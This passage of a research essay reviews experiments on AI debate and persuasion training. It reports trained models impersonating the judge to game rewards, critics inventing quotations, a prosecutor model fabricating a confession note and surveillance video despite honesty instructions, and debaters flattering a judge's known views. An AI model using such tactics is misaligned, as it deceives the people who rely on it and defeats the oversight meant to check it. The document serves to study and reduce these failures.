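The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million. Bob asks her to split it into one figure for each half of the range. The two must add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob, who knows the true counts, points to it. Alice then has to split that figure too. After about 20 splits they reach a single number, and the judge only has to check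 whether it is prime. The judge could not have counted all the primes but can still see that Alice was wrong. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

To make the argument general, Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a quick procedure *H* that answers yes or no. If Alice makes a statement *x* about a question *q* and Bob replies with *y*, Alice can be sure of winning when

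∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

is true, meaning that there is some statement *x* that gets a yes whatever Bob replies. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, perfect players can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. (Complexity theorists call this class of problems PSPACE.) The result assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and players with unlimited computing power, so Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

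They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels chosen at random, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge chose. With four pixels, the honest player's win rate fell from 85.2% to 59.7% when the liar no longer had to commit. Having to name a digit in advance is a small version of Elster's consistency constraint, and the liar did much worse under it. But the players couldn't fake a pixel, and most arguments contain no evidence that a judge can trust as much.

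### When nobody can find the false step

Bob beat Alice because he knew the true count for every part of the range. Suppose he knows only that her total is wrong, perhaps because it contradicts a theorem. He then has to guess which half contains the error about 20 times in a row, and his chance of being right every time is about one in a million. Once he guesses wrong, he is attacking a true figure, and the judge will side with Alice.

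Researchers call an argument like Alice's obfuscated, meaning that it contains a false step that even an opponent who is sure the conclusion is wrong can't find. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) studied debates between people about short stories, and left the question of whether such arguments would become an obstacle in practice to later work on harder questions.

The original theory also let the honest player use an exponential amount of computation, far more than any real system could perform. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest player can win with a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest player that uses exponentially many. A later design, prover-estimator debate, is meant to reduce the risk from obfuscated arguments.

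A judge can also fail to follow a debate that contains no hidden error. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements, of which a person can follow only three at a time. The judge might check every step and still lose track of the overall argument.

### From early tests to training

In most early debate experiments with language models, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, and each argued for an assigned answer to a question about it. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that such debates helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained models to debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and the judge's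 accuracy rose by four percentage points. They found no such gain from training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment, published in August 2026, comes closer to the original proposal because the model chooses its own answer. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. One copy of the model acted as the solver and another as the critic. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

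The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the true answers set the reward. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 points out of 4.7). The critic's effect after the peak matters more than this small gain. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With one, its accuracy stayed near the peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before. This stability is valuable because a trainer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop.

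The solver trained without a critic learned to write comments posing as the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Over the whole run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained against a critic didn't learn these tricks, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

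Nobody told the solver which answer to defend, so this is evidence that debate training can improve a model's conclusions as well as its arguments. It is the mathematical counterpart of the judgement link.

### What the critic learned

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capitals, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

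By the end of training, the models did what the judge rewarded, and the instructions in their prompts made little difference. One version of the prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because its reward was the share of votes the solver lost. When the researchers instead told the solver to give wrong answers, it went back to solving the problems correctly as training continued.

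A weaker judge rewarded worse behaviour. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the solver also wrote its replies in capitals.

The researchers also tested whether truth has the advantage by using the true answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately, but it improved only slowly when trained to convince the frozen judge of the correct verdict. Getting a weak judge to believe that a solution is wrong is evidently a different skill from knowing that it is.

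Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about a critic that lies. They compare it to a highly motivated defence lawyer, and after training they keep only the solver's first answer. But the solver and the critic share the same parameters, so the trained model has also practised exaggerating and quibbling. The prompt separates the two roles during training, but it may not when a user asks the finished model to find fault with a landlord's letter. The researchers leave the connection between debate training and behaviours such as deception and sycophancy to future work.

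### Better solutions despite a misled judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, also on mathematics, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were correct, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes called a solution correct at first and then denounced it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

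The solver could improve while the judge got worse because reinforcement learning compares each answer with others from the same batch. Suppose the critic's objections are so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive more reward on average, so training still favours them, as it will whenever the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

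This would not be very reassuring in a moral dispute if the critic's rhetoric worked better against one party than the other. Suppose judges more readily believe that tenants exaggerate than that landlords do. A critic could then persuade judges to reject fair rulings for tenants more often than unfair rulings for landlords, and training would push the solver towards siding with landlords.

### When a critic helps the judge

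In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after hearing a critic than after hearing only the solver's defence. They did not train any models. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on visual puzzles that require working out a hidden rule. The last column gives the change in a 100-point score that weighs the judge's success at recognising right answers and wrong answers equally.

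| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

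The first change falls to +7.3 with a simpler prompt, and the second and third are too small to distinguish from zero. A debater that is stronger than its judge doesn't always help the judge. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge but didn't help it, while Qwen3.5-122B was only about 9 points ahead and helped a lot.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that distinguished the pairs where debate worked from those where it failed. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate failed, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from endorsing wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that,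 with only five pairs, the rule is a well-supported guess.

### Whether the critic needs training

If critics learn to bully judges, a trainer might prefer not to train them. Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this with a cheaper substitute for training called best-of-*n*. They had a model write many solutions and many critiques of each, and then favoured the solutions that the judge scored highest and the critiques that lowered the score most. If the model draws *n* answers from a pool of *N*, with replacement, and keeps the best, an answer ranked *r* from the bottom survives with probability

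(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With a pool of 50 and 10 draws, the judge's top-rated answer is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% if the model picks at random. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic led to judge hacking, in which the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference.

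Kenton and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In preliminary runs, their solver did no better with a fixed critic than with no critic, so they consider it essential to train the two together. The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Best-of-*n* can only choose among answers the model already gives fairly often, while thousands of training updates can teach a solver new ways to exploit a critic that never adapts. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 questions in their main tests, and they say their method couldn't detect a small benefit from a better critic.

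### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Wells and colleagues to how much room the solver had to improve. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, so they had to restrict its reasoning to make the task harder. If a solver makes few mistakes, a critic that must always attack will mostly attack correct work, so it learns to make unfounded criticism sound convincing. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which gave the critic real errors to find.

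Length limits probably matter at least as much, since without them Kenton and colleagues' critic overwhelmed the judge. The researchers now expect debate training to produce judge hacking by default unless the trainer restricts the players.

Having the last word also helps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found a significant bias towards the second speaker when debaters took turns. But this can't be the main explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' successful runs. Letting the solver reply has had mixed results. It helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge but not their normal one. Gould and colleagues found that a reply raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, both sides spoke at once and further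 rounds added nothing. A reply seems most useful when the judge can't check the criticism without help.

### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge may want a particular answer to be right, as a landlord might when judging a deposit dispute, though this is rare in mathematics. Irving and colleagues worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and later experiments have tested this on questions of fact.

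Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, arranged so that about half started with a false general belief. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy stayed about the same when people talked to a single adviser that argued for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate also improved accuracy on claims about COVID-19, by about seven points both among people who accepted the scientific consensus and among sceptics. A single adviser improved the sceptics' accuracy somewhat less and reduced accuracy among people who accepted the consensus.

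AI judges, which set the reward in most training, were less dependable. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's judging accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. When AI judges deliberated in panels whose members were all alike, a minority that started out right gave in more often than one that started out wrong. The opposite happened in diverse panels, which supports drawing judges from different backgrounds.

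Some kinds of manipulation work on people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater in each of 196 trials used an argument that exploited a known bias, and judges sided with that debater 62% of the time. Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence. In the deposit dispute, that would favour arguments about photographs of the wall over arguments about what is fair.

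### What could replace the answer key

The true answers never influenced Kenton and colleagues' solver during debate training, but without them, the solver that impersonated the judge would have looked the most successful, because its reward rose the most. An honest critic could also point to something definite because the problems were mathematical, whereas in a deposit dispute a critic can do that only where the disagreement is about facts.

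Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers, where they expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk. They suggest using a more powerful model that takes no part in the training as a stand-in for the truth. This would catch tricks that work only on weak judges. But if the judge and the stronger model had both learned from the same sort of text to trust landlords more than tenants, the stronger model would confirm the judge's bias.

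*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes a more promising substitute. It starts from an experiment in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, giving some applicants white-sounding names and others African American-sounding ones. Employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. The paper therefore suggests holding debates about such résumés to see whether judges discriminate less.

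The role-swap test works on the same principle, so it could serve as a partial answer key that measures partiality even when no one knows the right verdict. The trainer would still have to add cases where one side is plainly in the wrong, and disputes about facts would need evidence the judge can check. Even then, the trainer couldn't use the key to decide between a contractualist verdict and a utilitarian one.

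### An opponent who can expose partiality

A trainer could use a partial key to set the reward directly, without a debate. But the trainer can swap the parties only in disputes prepared for that purpose, and a critic might find double standards that nobody thought to test for. To do this, the critic would need to see what the solver had said in other cases. It could then quote the solver's earlier principle back at it, as the leasing company does to the landlord with the van.

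This arrangement could meet both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions. The critic would know something the judge didn't, and the judge could check the accusation by comparing two passages. The trainer would have to make sure the quotations were real, because Kenton and colleagues' critic made up some quotations when the judge was weak. Arnesen and colleagues' debates already marked which quotations from the story were genuine.

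The solver could still reply that the two cases differ, perhaps because one tenant stayed for four years and the other for six. The judge must then decide whether that difference justifies a different verdict or is just an excuse, which is itself a moral judgement. An opponent rewarded for winning would also accuse fair rulings of partiality whenever the judge might believe it. The opponent therefore narrows the judge's question from "who should get the £600?" to "does this difference matter?", but doesn't answer it.

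A critic also gains nothing by exposing a bias that the judge shares. If the judge thinks landlords deserve the benefit of the doubt, a critic that objects to favouritism towards them will lose and learn to attack something else. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that would make good judges better but could make biased ones worse. The hope it describes is that biased judges will be willing to adjust when someone points out their bias.

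The best direct evidence on moral questions suggests that debaters put the judge's views ahead of their own. In 2025, Carro and colleagues recorded four models' opinions on moral dilemmas and contested questions, and kept 145 on which the models' answers stayed the same when the questions were reworded. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and asked it which side it wanted to argue. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. Irving and colleagues' rule that nobody has to lie therefore left the models free to flatter a judge whose opinions they knew. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, which gives some support to the idea that sincerity has an advantage, but another model rated their insincere arguments as better written. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and had not been trained on the debates.

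A debater can also be partial when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them for reasons of its own. A solver might rightly award the tenant her £600 but choose true facts that make landlords in general look greedy, which influences how the judge sees the next case. In their mathematical model, a debater can slant each statement too slightly to lose, yet the information it gives the judge about an unrelated matter adds up over many rounds. As a remedy, they let the cross-examiner look for discrepancies that persist across rounds. With favouritism too, each ruling is often defensible by itself and the bias visible only across many rulings, so a critic who sees one dispute at a time will miss it.

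In their proposal, Irving and colleagues asked for experiments on moral questions with biased judges. A trainer could run one now by training two copies of a model on the same disputes, one against a critic that sees only the current ruling and the other against a critic that can quote the ruling on the swapped version. The trainer would then remove the critic and the judge and compare how often each copy's verdict changes under the role-swap test, using disputes unlike those in training. If only the second copy improved, the improvement would be due to the threat of exposure rather than practice at debating.

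## Training models to change the minds of simulated audiences

Kenton and colleagues' critic exaggerated and invented quotations, but it had to argue against a solver that was also trying to win. People reading a sales pitch or a campaign speech usually hear only one side. Several groups have trained models for this situation by rewarding them when a simulated listener changes its mind. Wen and colleagues had already reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on people's approval can teach a model to mislead the people judging it.

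### A prosecutor with a fixed file

The Old Bailey experiment by Wei and colleagues (October 2026) is the most informative because its setting makes lies easy to spot. Its games come from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and are built from the court's records between 1674 and 1913. Each game gives the prosecutor a numbered list of evidence from a real trial. If the prosecutor mentions a witness who isn't on the list, it has made that witness up.

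Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 games and tested them on another 100. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, which stayed frozen and replied after each of three rounds. The reward was the juror's shift in belief plus the small formatting bonus:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f

Here μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probabilities of guilt at the start and after the third round, and r_f is the formatting score. A neutral juror started at 0.5, and a stubborn one at 0.1 with instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments.

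Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 steps of training, both models shifted it by 0.86. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the juror finished about 96% sure of guilt on average, even though the evidence was much stronger in some cases than in others.

Fabrication grew faster than persuasion during training. Against the stubborn juror, the models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. By the end, Qwen3-4B gave false information in 73% of its games if it had trained against a neutral juror, and in nearly all of them if it had trained against a stubborn one. This fits the earlier calculation that lies are more valuable when the listener is more demanding. The researchers hadn't asked for lies, and the prosecutor's standard instructions included the sentence "Be honest about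 what you present."

In one test case, a sailor accused two men, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge, of stealing his bag of clothes after inviting him to supper. After the first round, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45%, saying it had seen no confession and no eyewitness testimony to the theft. In the second round, the trained Qwen3-4B produced a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read "I took the clothes", along with surveillance video from a public house, timed to the minute. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist at the time. The model invented evidence to fill the gaps the juror had named, rather than answering the juror's doubts as someone trying to justify a conviction would.

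The habit of making up claims carried over to two tasks the models hadn't trained on, both from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. In one, a seller who knows five facts about a house tries to get a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. Both trained models made up substantially more claims than before training, and Qwen3-8B made up more than twice as many. This is some evidence about conduct, since the models used a way of speaking learned in court on tasks where nobody had rewarded it. However, the nutrition test had only 28 versions, all built from the same five facts.

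### Honest arguments also paid

To test whether the juror responded only to bad behaviour, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games from the untrained models and checked which strategies went with the largest shifts in belief. In some of these games, they had told the prosecutor to use a single named strategy. Before comparing strategies, they removed the average effect of each case and of each combination of model and prompt, so that a strategy would not look effective only because it turned up in easy cases.

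Misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts, but logical appeal and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point) were also associated with them. So the training rewarded honest argument too, but it rewarded sound inferences and invented confessions on the same basis. A prosecutor with little evidence can keep inventing documents after it has run out of sound inferences.

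The third misaligned strategy near the top was "belief coercion", which was often milder than its name suggests. It includes telling the juror that the evidence now pushes the probability of guilt above 90%. A human juror could easily ignore that, but a model that has to write down a probability may move its estimate towards the number it has just read. In that case, the prosecutor has found a weakness in the juror model, which isn't coercion in the ordinary sense.

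### Listeners told to trust the speaker

The juror also had a reason to believe the surveillance video, because it had been told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal "is always true". This brings the chance of discovery in the earlier arithmetic close to zero. The experiment therefore shows what training does when the listener trusts the speaker's facts, as a patient often trusts a nutritionist's. The model might have learned something different if the listener could have asked to see the note.

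Cheng and You gave their listener similar instructions, saying that the speaker had designed its message to influence the listener but still used information objectively. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, to argue for contested claims, such as that seatbelt laws exist mainly to raise money. In three-round conversations, training raised the listener's average gain in support from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. The gain also rose with two listeners the model hadn't trained against, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with one and from 0.80 to 0.87 with the other, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But the choice of listener mattered far more than training, since the untrained speaker moved the most persuadable listener by 1.34 points.

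It is hard to say whether these gains came from better arguments. Cheng and You report that the trained models put more information in their messages and calibrated it better. When they had a model classify the strategies speakers used, the most common were evidence, credibility and impact. However, a classifier can label a message "evidence" without checking that the evidence exists. In one of their transcripts, DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive model they tested, tells the listener that a German school curriculum cut "bullying stigma" by 40%. The score doesn't depend on whether such claims are true, so a model could raise it by reasoning better or by inventing things more confidently.

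To check whether the simulated listener behaved plausibly, 45 people read 149 conversations. They judged that the listener had changed its view in a reasonable direction 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third. This supports using a model as a stand-in for human listeners, although people can find a change of view reasonable without being persuaded by the same message themselves.

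### Whether the model can tell that it is lying

Wei and colleagues call a fabrication deception if the model knows the claim is unsupported, and hallucination if the model has lost track of what the evidence contains. To tell the two apart, they took 100 invented claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was an accurate fact about the case. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it was back in the middle of its own argument when the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer for the record.

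Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the lies had become more blatant. But when the researchers showed every version of a model the same false claims, the later versions accepted more of them as true. All versions also made more mistakes when back in the role of prosecutor.

This is one of the few results here that bear on the judgement link, and it is evidence against the hope that practice at arguing improves judgement. It resembles what Schwardmann and colleagues found in human debaters, whose beliefs about facts shifted towards the side they had to defend. But the parallel may be weaker than it looks. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that had just become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would have produced the same results.

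### Guidance, examples and penalties

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which strategies are forbidden. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies on their list and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. They then also fine-tuned each model on 614 example games in which the auditor had found no forbidden strategy. The reductions were 19% and 27% when the model had written the examples itself, and 45% and 16% when GPT-5.4-mini had written them.

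Most of this improvement disappeared once the models trained for belief shift again, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest. In an assault case, Qwen3-4B listed the forbidden strategies in its private reasoning, promised to avoid false claims, and then presented a threatening letter that didn't exist. It dated the letter 1 November 1849 and said this was a week before the attack, which happened on 3 November.

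Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted a penalty for each forbidden strategy:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f − 0.3 Σ xₖ

Here xₖ is 1 if the auditor finds strategy *k* anywhere in the game and 0 if it doesn't. With guidance and penalties, the average number of forbidden strategies fell by 57% for Qwen3-4B and 55% for Qwen3-8B over 200 steps. But persuasiveness, measured by belief shift, improved by only about 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% under the original reward and prompt.

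Adding the GPT-5.4-mini examples gave the best trade-off between persuading and avoiding forbidden strategies. Use of forbidden strategies fell by 72% and 61%, while belief shift improved by 31% and 49%. On both together, the small models roughly matched GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The examples probably help because reinforcement learning can only strengthen arguments that a model already sometimes produces, and a small model rarely produces a persuasive honest argument on its own.

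Penalties reduced coercive strategies more than distortions of fact. One possible reason is that, under the formula, a lie can add more to the reward than the penalty removes. For example, if a false confession raises the juror's final belief by 0.4 and the penalty is 0.3, the lie still increases the reward even if the auditor catches it every time. And because xₖ records only whether a strategy appeared, a second invented document adds no further penalty. A trainer could fix this by penalizing each false claim, or by making the penalty larger than the most a lie could add to the reward.

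Models trained to recognise fabrications became almost perfect at it but used about as many forbidden strategies as before. The penalised models behaved better without getting noticeably better at recognising fabrications. At least in these models, the ability to recognise lies could change separately from the tendency to tell them.

All these counts come from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which served as juror, auditor and source of the penalty. A model trained on an auditor's verdicts may learn to lie in ways that this auditor misses, and the auditor's count would then show an improvement. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, but they saw the verdicts before giving their own. None of the 30 games came from the runs trained on belief shift alone, where fabrication was worst. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror produced similar trade-offs, so the results don't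 depend on the weaknesses of one juror model.

Abdulhai and colleagues propose measuring deception by its effect on the listener. Suppose a buyer is 50% sure that a house has a garage, when it has none. If the seller praises the easy parking and the buyer becomes 80% sure, the buyer's belief has moved further from the truth, even if no sentence was false. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than the existing measures they tested. They used it in reinforcement learning and report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. However, the method needs a known truth to compare beliefs with, so it could penalise a landlord's model for leaving a tenant with a false idea of how fast paint fades, but not for a biased view of who should bear the cost.

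### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. The title refers to competition that drives everyone to give up something they value. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch based on a real product description, a speech based on a candidate's biography, or a post based on a news article. It was instructed to stay faithful to the source. An audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then chose between the two versions.

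The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever version the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of the two versions.

The paper's abstract reports harms alongside each gain. Sales rose by 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Vote share rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Social media engagement rose by 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. El and Zou kept these figures when they presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

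A 6.3% gain in sales means that the trained model beat the untrained version in 56.3% of comparisons instead of 50%. That gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the rise in deception paired with it comes from Llama with text feedback. In the elections pair, the gain and the harm come from two different models. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same trained model, and covers only text feedback. Gains are in percentage points above 50%, and the other columns show the share of messages in which an auditor found the behaviour.

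| Task and behaviour | Qwen: gain | Qwen: before and after | Llama: gain | Llama: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
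| Social media: unsafe encouragement | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Each test set had 1,024 items, so the 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches, from roughly 23 to 27. When the researchers ran the same auditor on the untrained model's pitches three times, it counted between 18 and 26 deceptive ones, so we can't conclude much from the rise. The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much larger than that variation. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, even though Llama also became more popular.

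The auditor, GPT-4o, answered one narrow question about each behaviour. For disinformation, it checked whether the message contained numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the source. One post counted because it reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the article said at least 78. A false claim without a number wouldn't have counted. For populism, the auditor looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". People who checked 100 messages mostly agreed with the auditor, except on unsafe encouragement, where the auditor missed four of the ten cases they identified.

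El and Zou also find that success and misbehaviour rose together in eight of ten combinations of model and behaviour. But they compared only three versions of each model (one untrained and two trained in different ways), so these correlations are weak evidence. The study supports the direction of Wei and colleagues' result, but its effects are much smaller. That isn't surprising, since El and Zou's models made a single pass over the winning messages, while the prosecutors went through many rounds of trial and error.

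Text feedback had a similar effect on misbehaviour to rejection fine-tuning, even though it made the models practise predicting 20 different reactions to their own words, which sounds like a step towards seeing other people's points of view. It also won over the audience slightly more often on average. Being able to predict a listener's objections is as useful for avoiding the subject as it is for answering them.

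### Whether a varied audience helped

El and Zou's auditor found more misbehaviour after training in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the audience was varied. It included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered Shakespearean actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Having to convince such different people might have been expected to push the models toward reasons everyone could accept.

The researchers repeated the work with listeners described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time misbehaviour rose in 13 of 20 comparisons. Unsafe encouragement mostly fell. Disinformation on social media also fell, except in one case where it rose by 77%. Populist rhetoric increased with both audiences, by an average of about 10% with the characters and 19% with the demographic profiles. El and Zou say these results support their findings. The results do support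 the findings about sales and populism, but the other findings seem to depend on the audience.

The set-up explains why variety among the simulated shoppers did so little. The model learned from whichever pitch the majority chose, so a pitch that pleased 11 shoppers and appalled nine did as well as one that pleased all 20. The shoppers also saw only the two pitches, not the product description. When a trained model said a watch case was silicone, none of them could have known that the description didn't mention it. The shoppers differed in personality, but they didn't have opposing interests, as a landlord and a tenant do, and none of them stood to lose from a claim that the others liked.

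Varied listeners can even make a model more persuasive. Cheng and colleagues simulated jurors who depart from ideal reasoning in ways that psychologists have measured. An ideal juror multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of the evidence. One of the alternatives, which the economist David Grether proposed, raises each part to a power:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

Suppose a juror starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence that is 36 times as likely if the defendant is guilty. An ideal juror, with α and β both equal to 1, moves to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If β is 0.5 instead, the juror treats the evidence as only six times as likely under guilt and moves to 40%. Prosecutors trained against a mixture of juror types achieved 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those trained only against ideal jurors, even when GPT-5-mini was the juror. Their arguments seemed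 to anticipate objections better and use weak evidence more carefully. The arguments may have improved, but we can't tell from belief change alone whether the prosecutors also became more honest.

### Honest and still one-sided

After training with guidance, examples and penalties, Qwen3-4B prosecuted Ackerman and Gutteridge again. This time it did not invent a note or a video. It relied mainly on what the constable had found and heard, and the juror's probability of guilt rose from 10% to 35% after the first round and to 82% after the second. But the model never mentioned Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room and put it on her own bed. That testimony was in the file, and it fits the defence's story of a misunderstanding better than it fits a theft.

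The 11 forbidden strategies don't include leaving out evidence. The permitted ones include time pressure, appeals to fear and guilt, and priming, defined as small cues that often work without the listener noticing. Many philosophers would call some of these manipulation. A prosecutor can also gain from the order in which it presents true evidence. Cheng and colleagues showed juror models the same items in different orders, and the models convicted more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first. An ideal juror who eventually saw everything would reach the same verdict whatever the order.

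A defence lawyer would have read out Mrs Ackerman's testimony, much as a critic in a debate points out what a solver has skipped. None of these experiments included such an opponent, because Wei and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of rewarding persuasion. Their results therefore describe speakers whom nobody contradicts.

The experiments also measured honesty rather than impartiality, and a prosecutor can be honest while still working for one side. Researchers could test whether advocacy changes a model's judgement by training one copy to prosecute and another to defend, then having both act as jurors in new cases. If the copy trained to prosecute convicted more often on the same evidence, practice at advocacy would have made the model partial, whether or not it had learned to lie. The populism count comes closest to measuring partiality, because campaign speeches that blame an enemy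 appeal to one group against another. One trained model's speech attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", where the untrained version had only praised the candidate for defending the Constitution. But the auditor counted phrases, so it would have missed a calm speech that proposed sacrificing one group for another.

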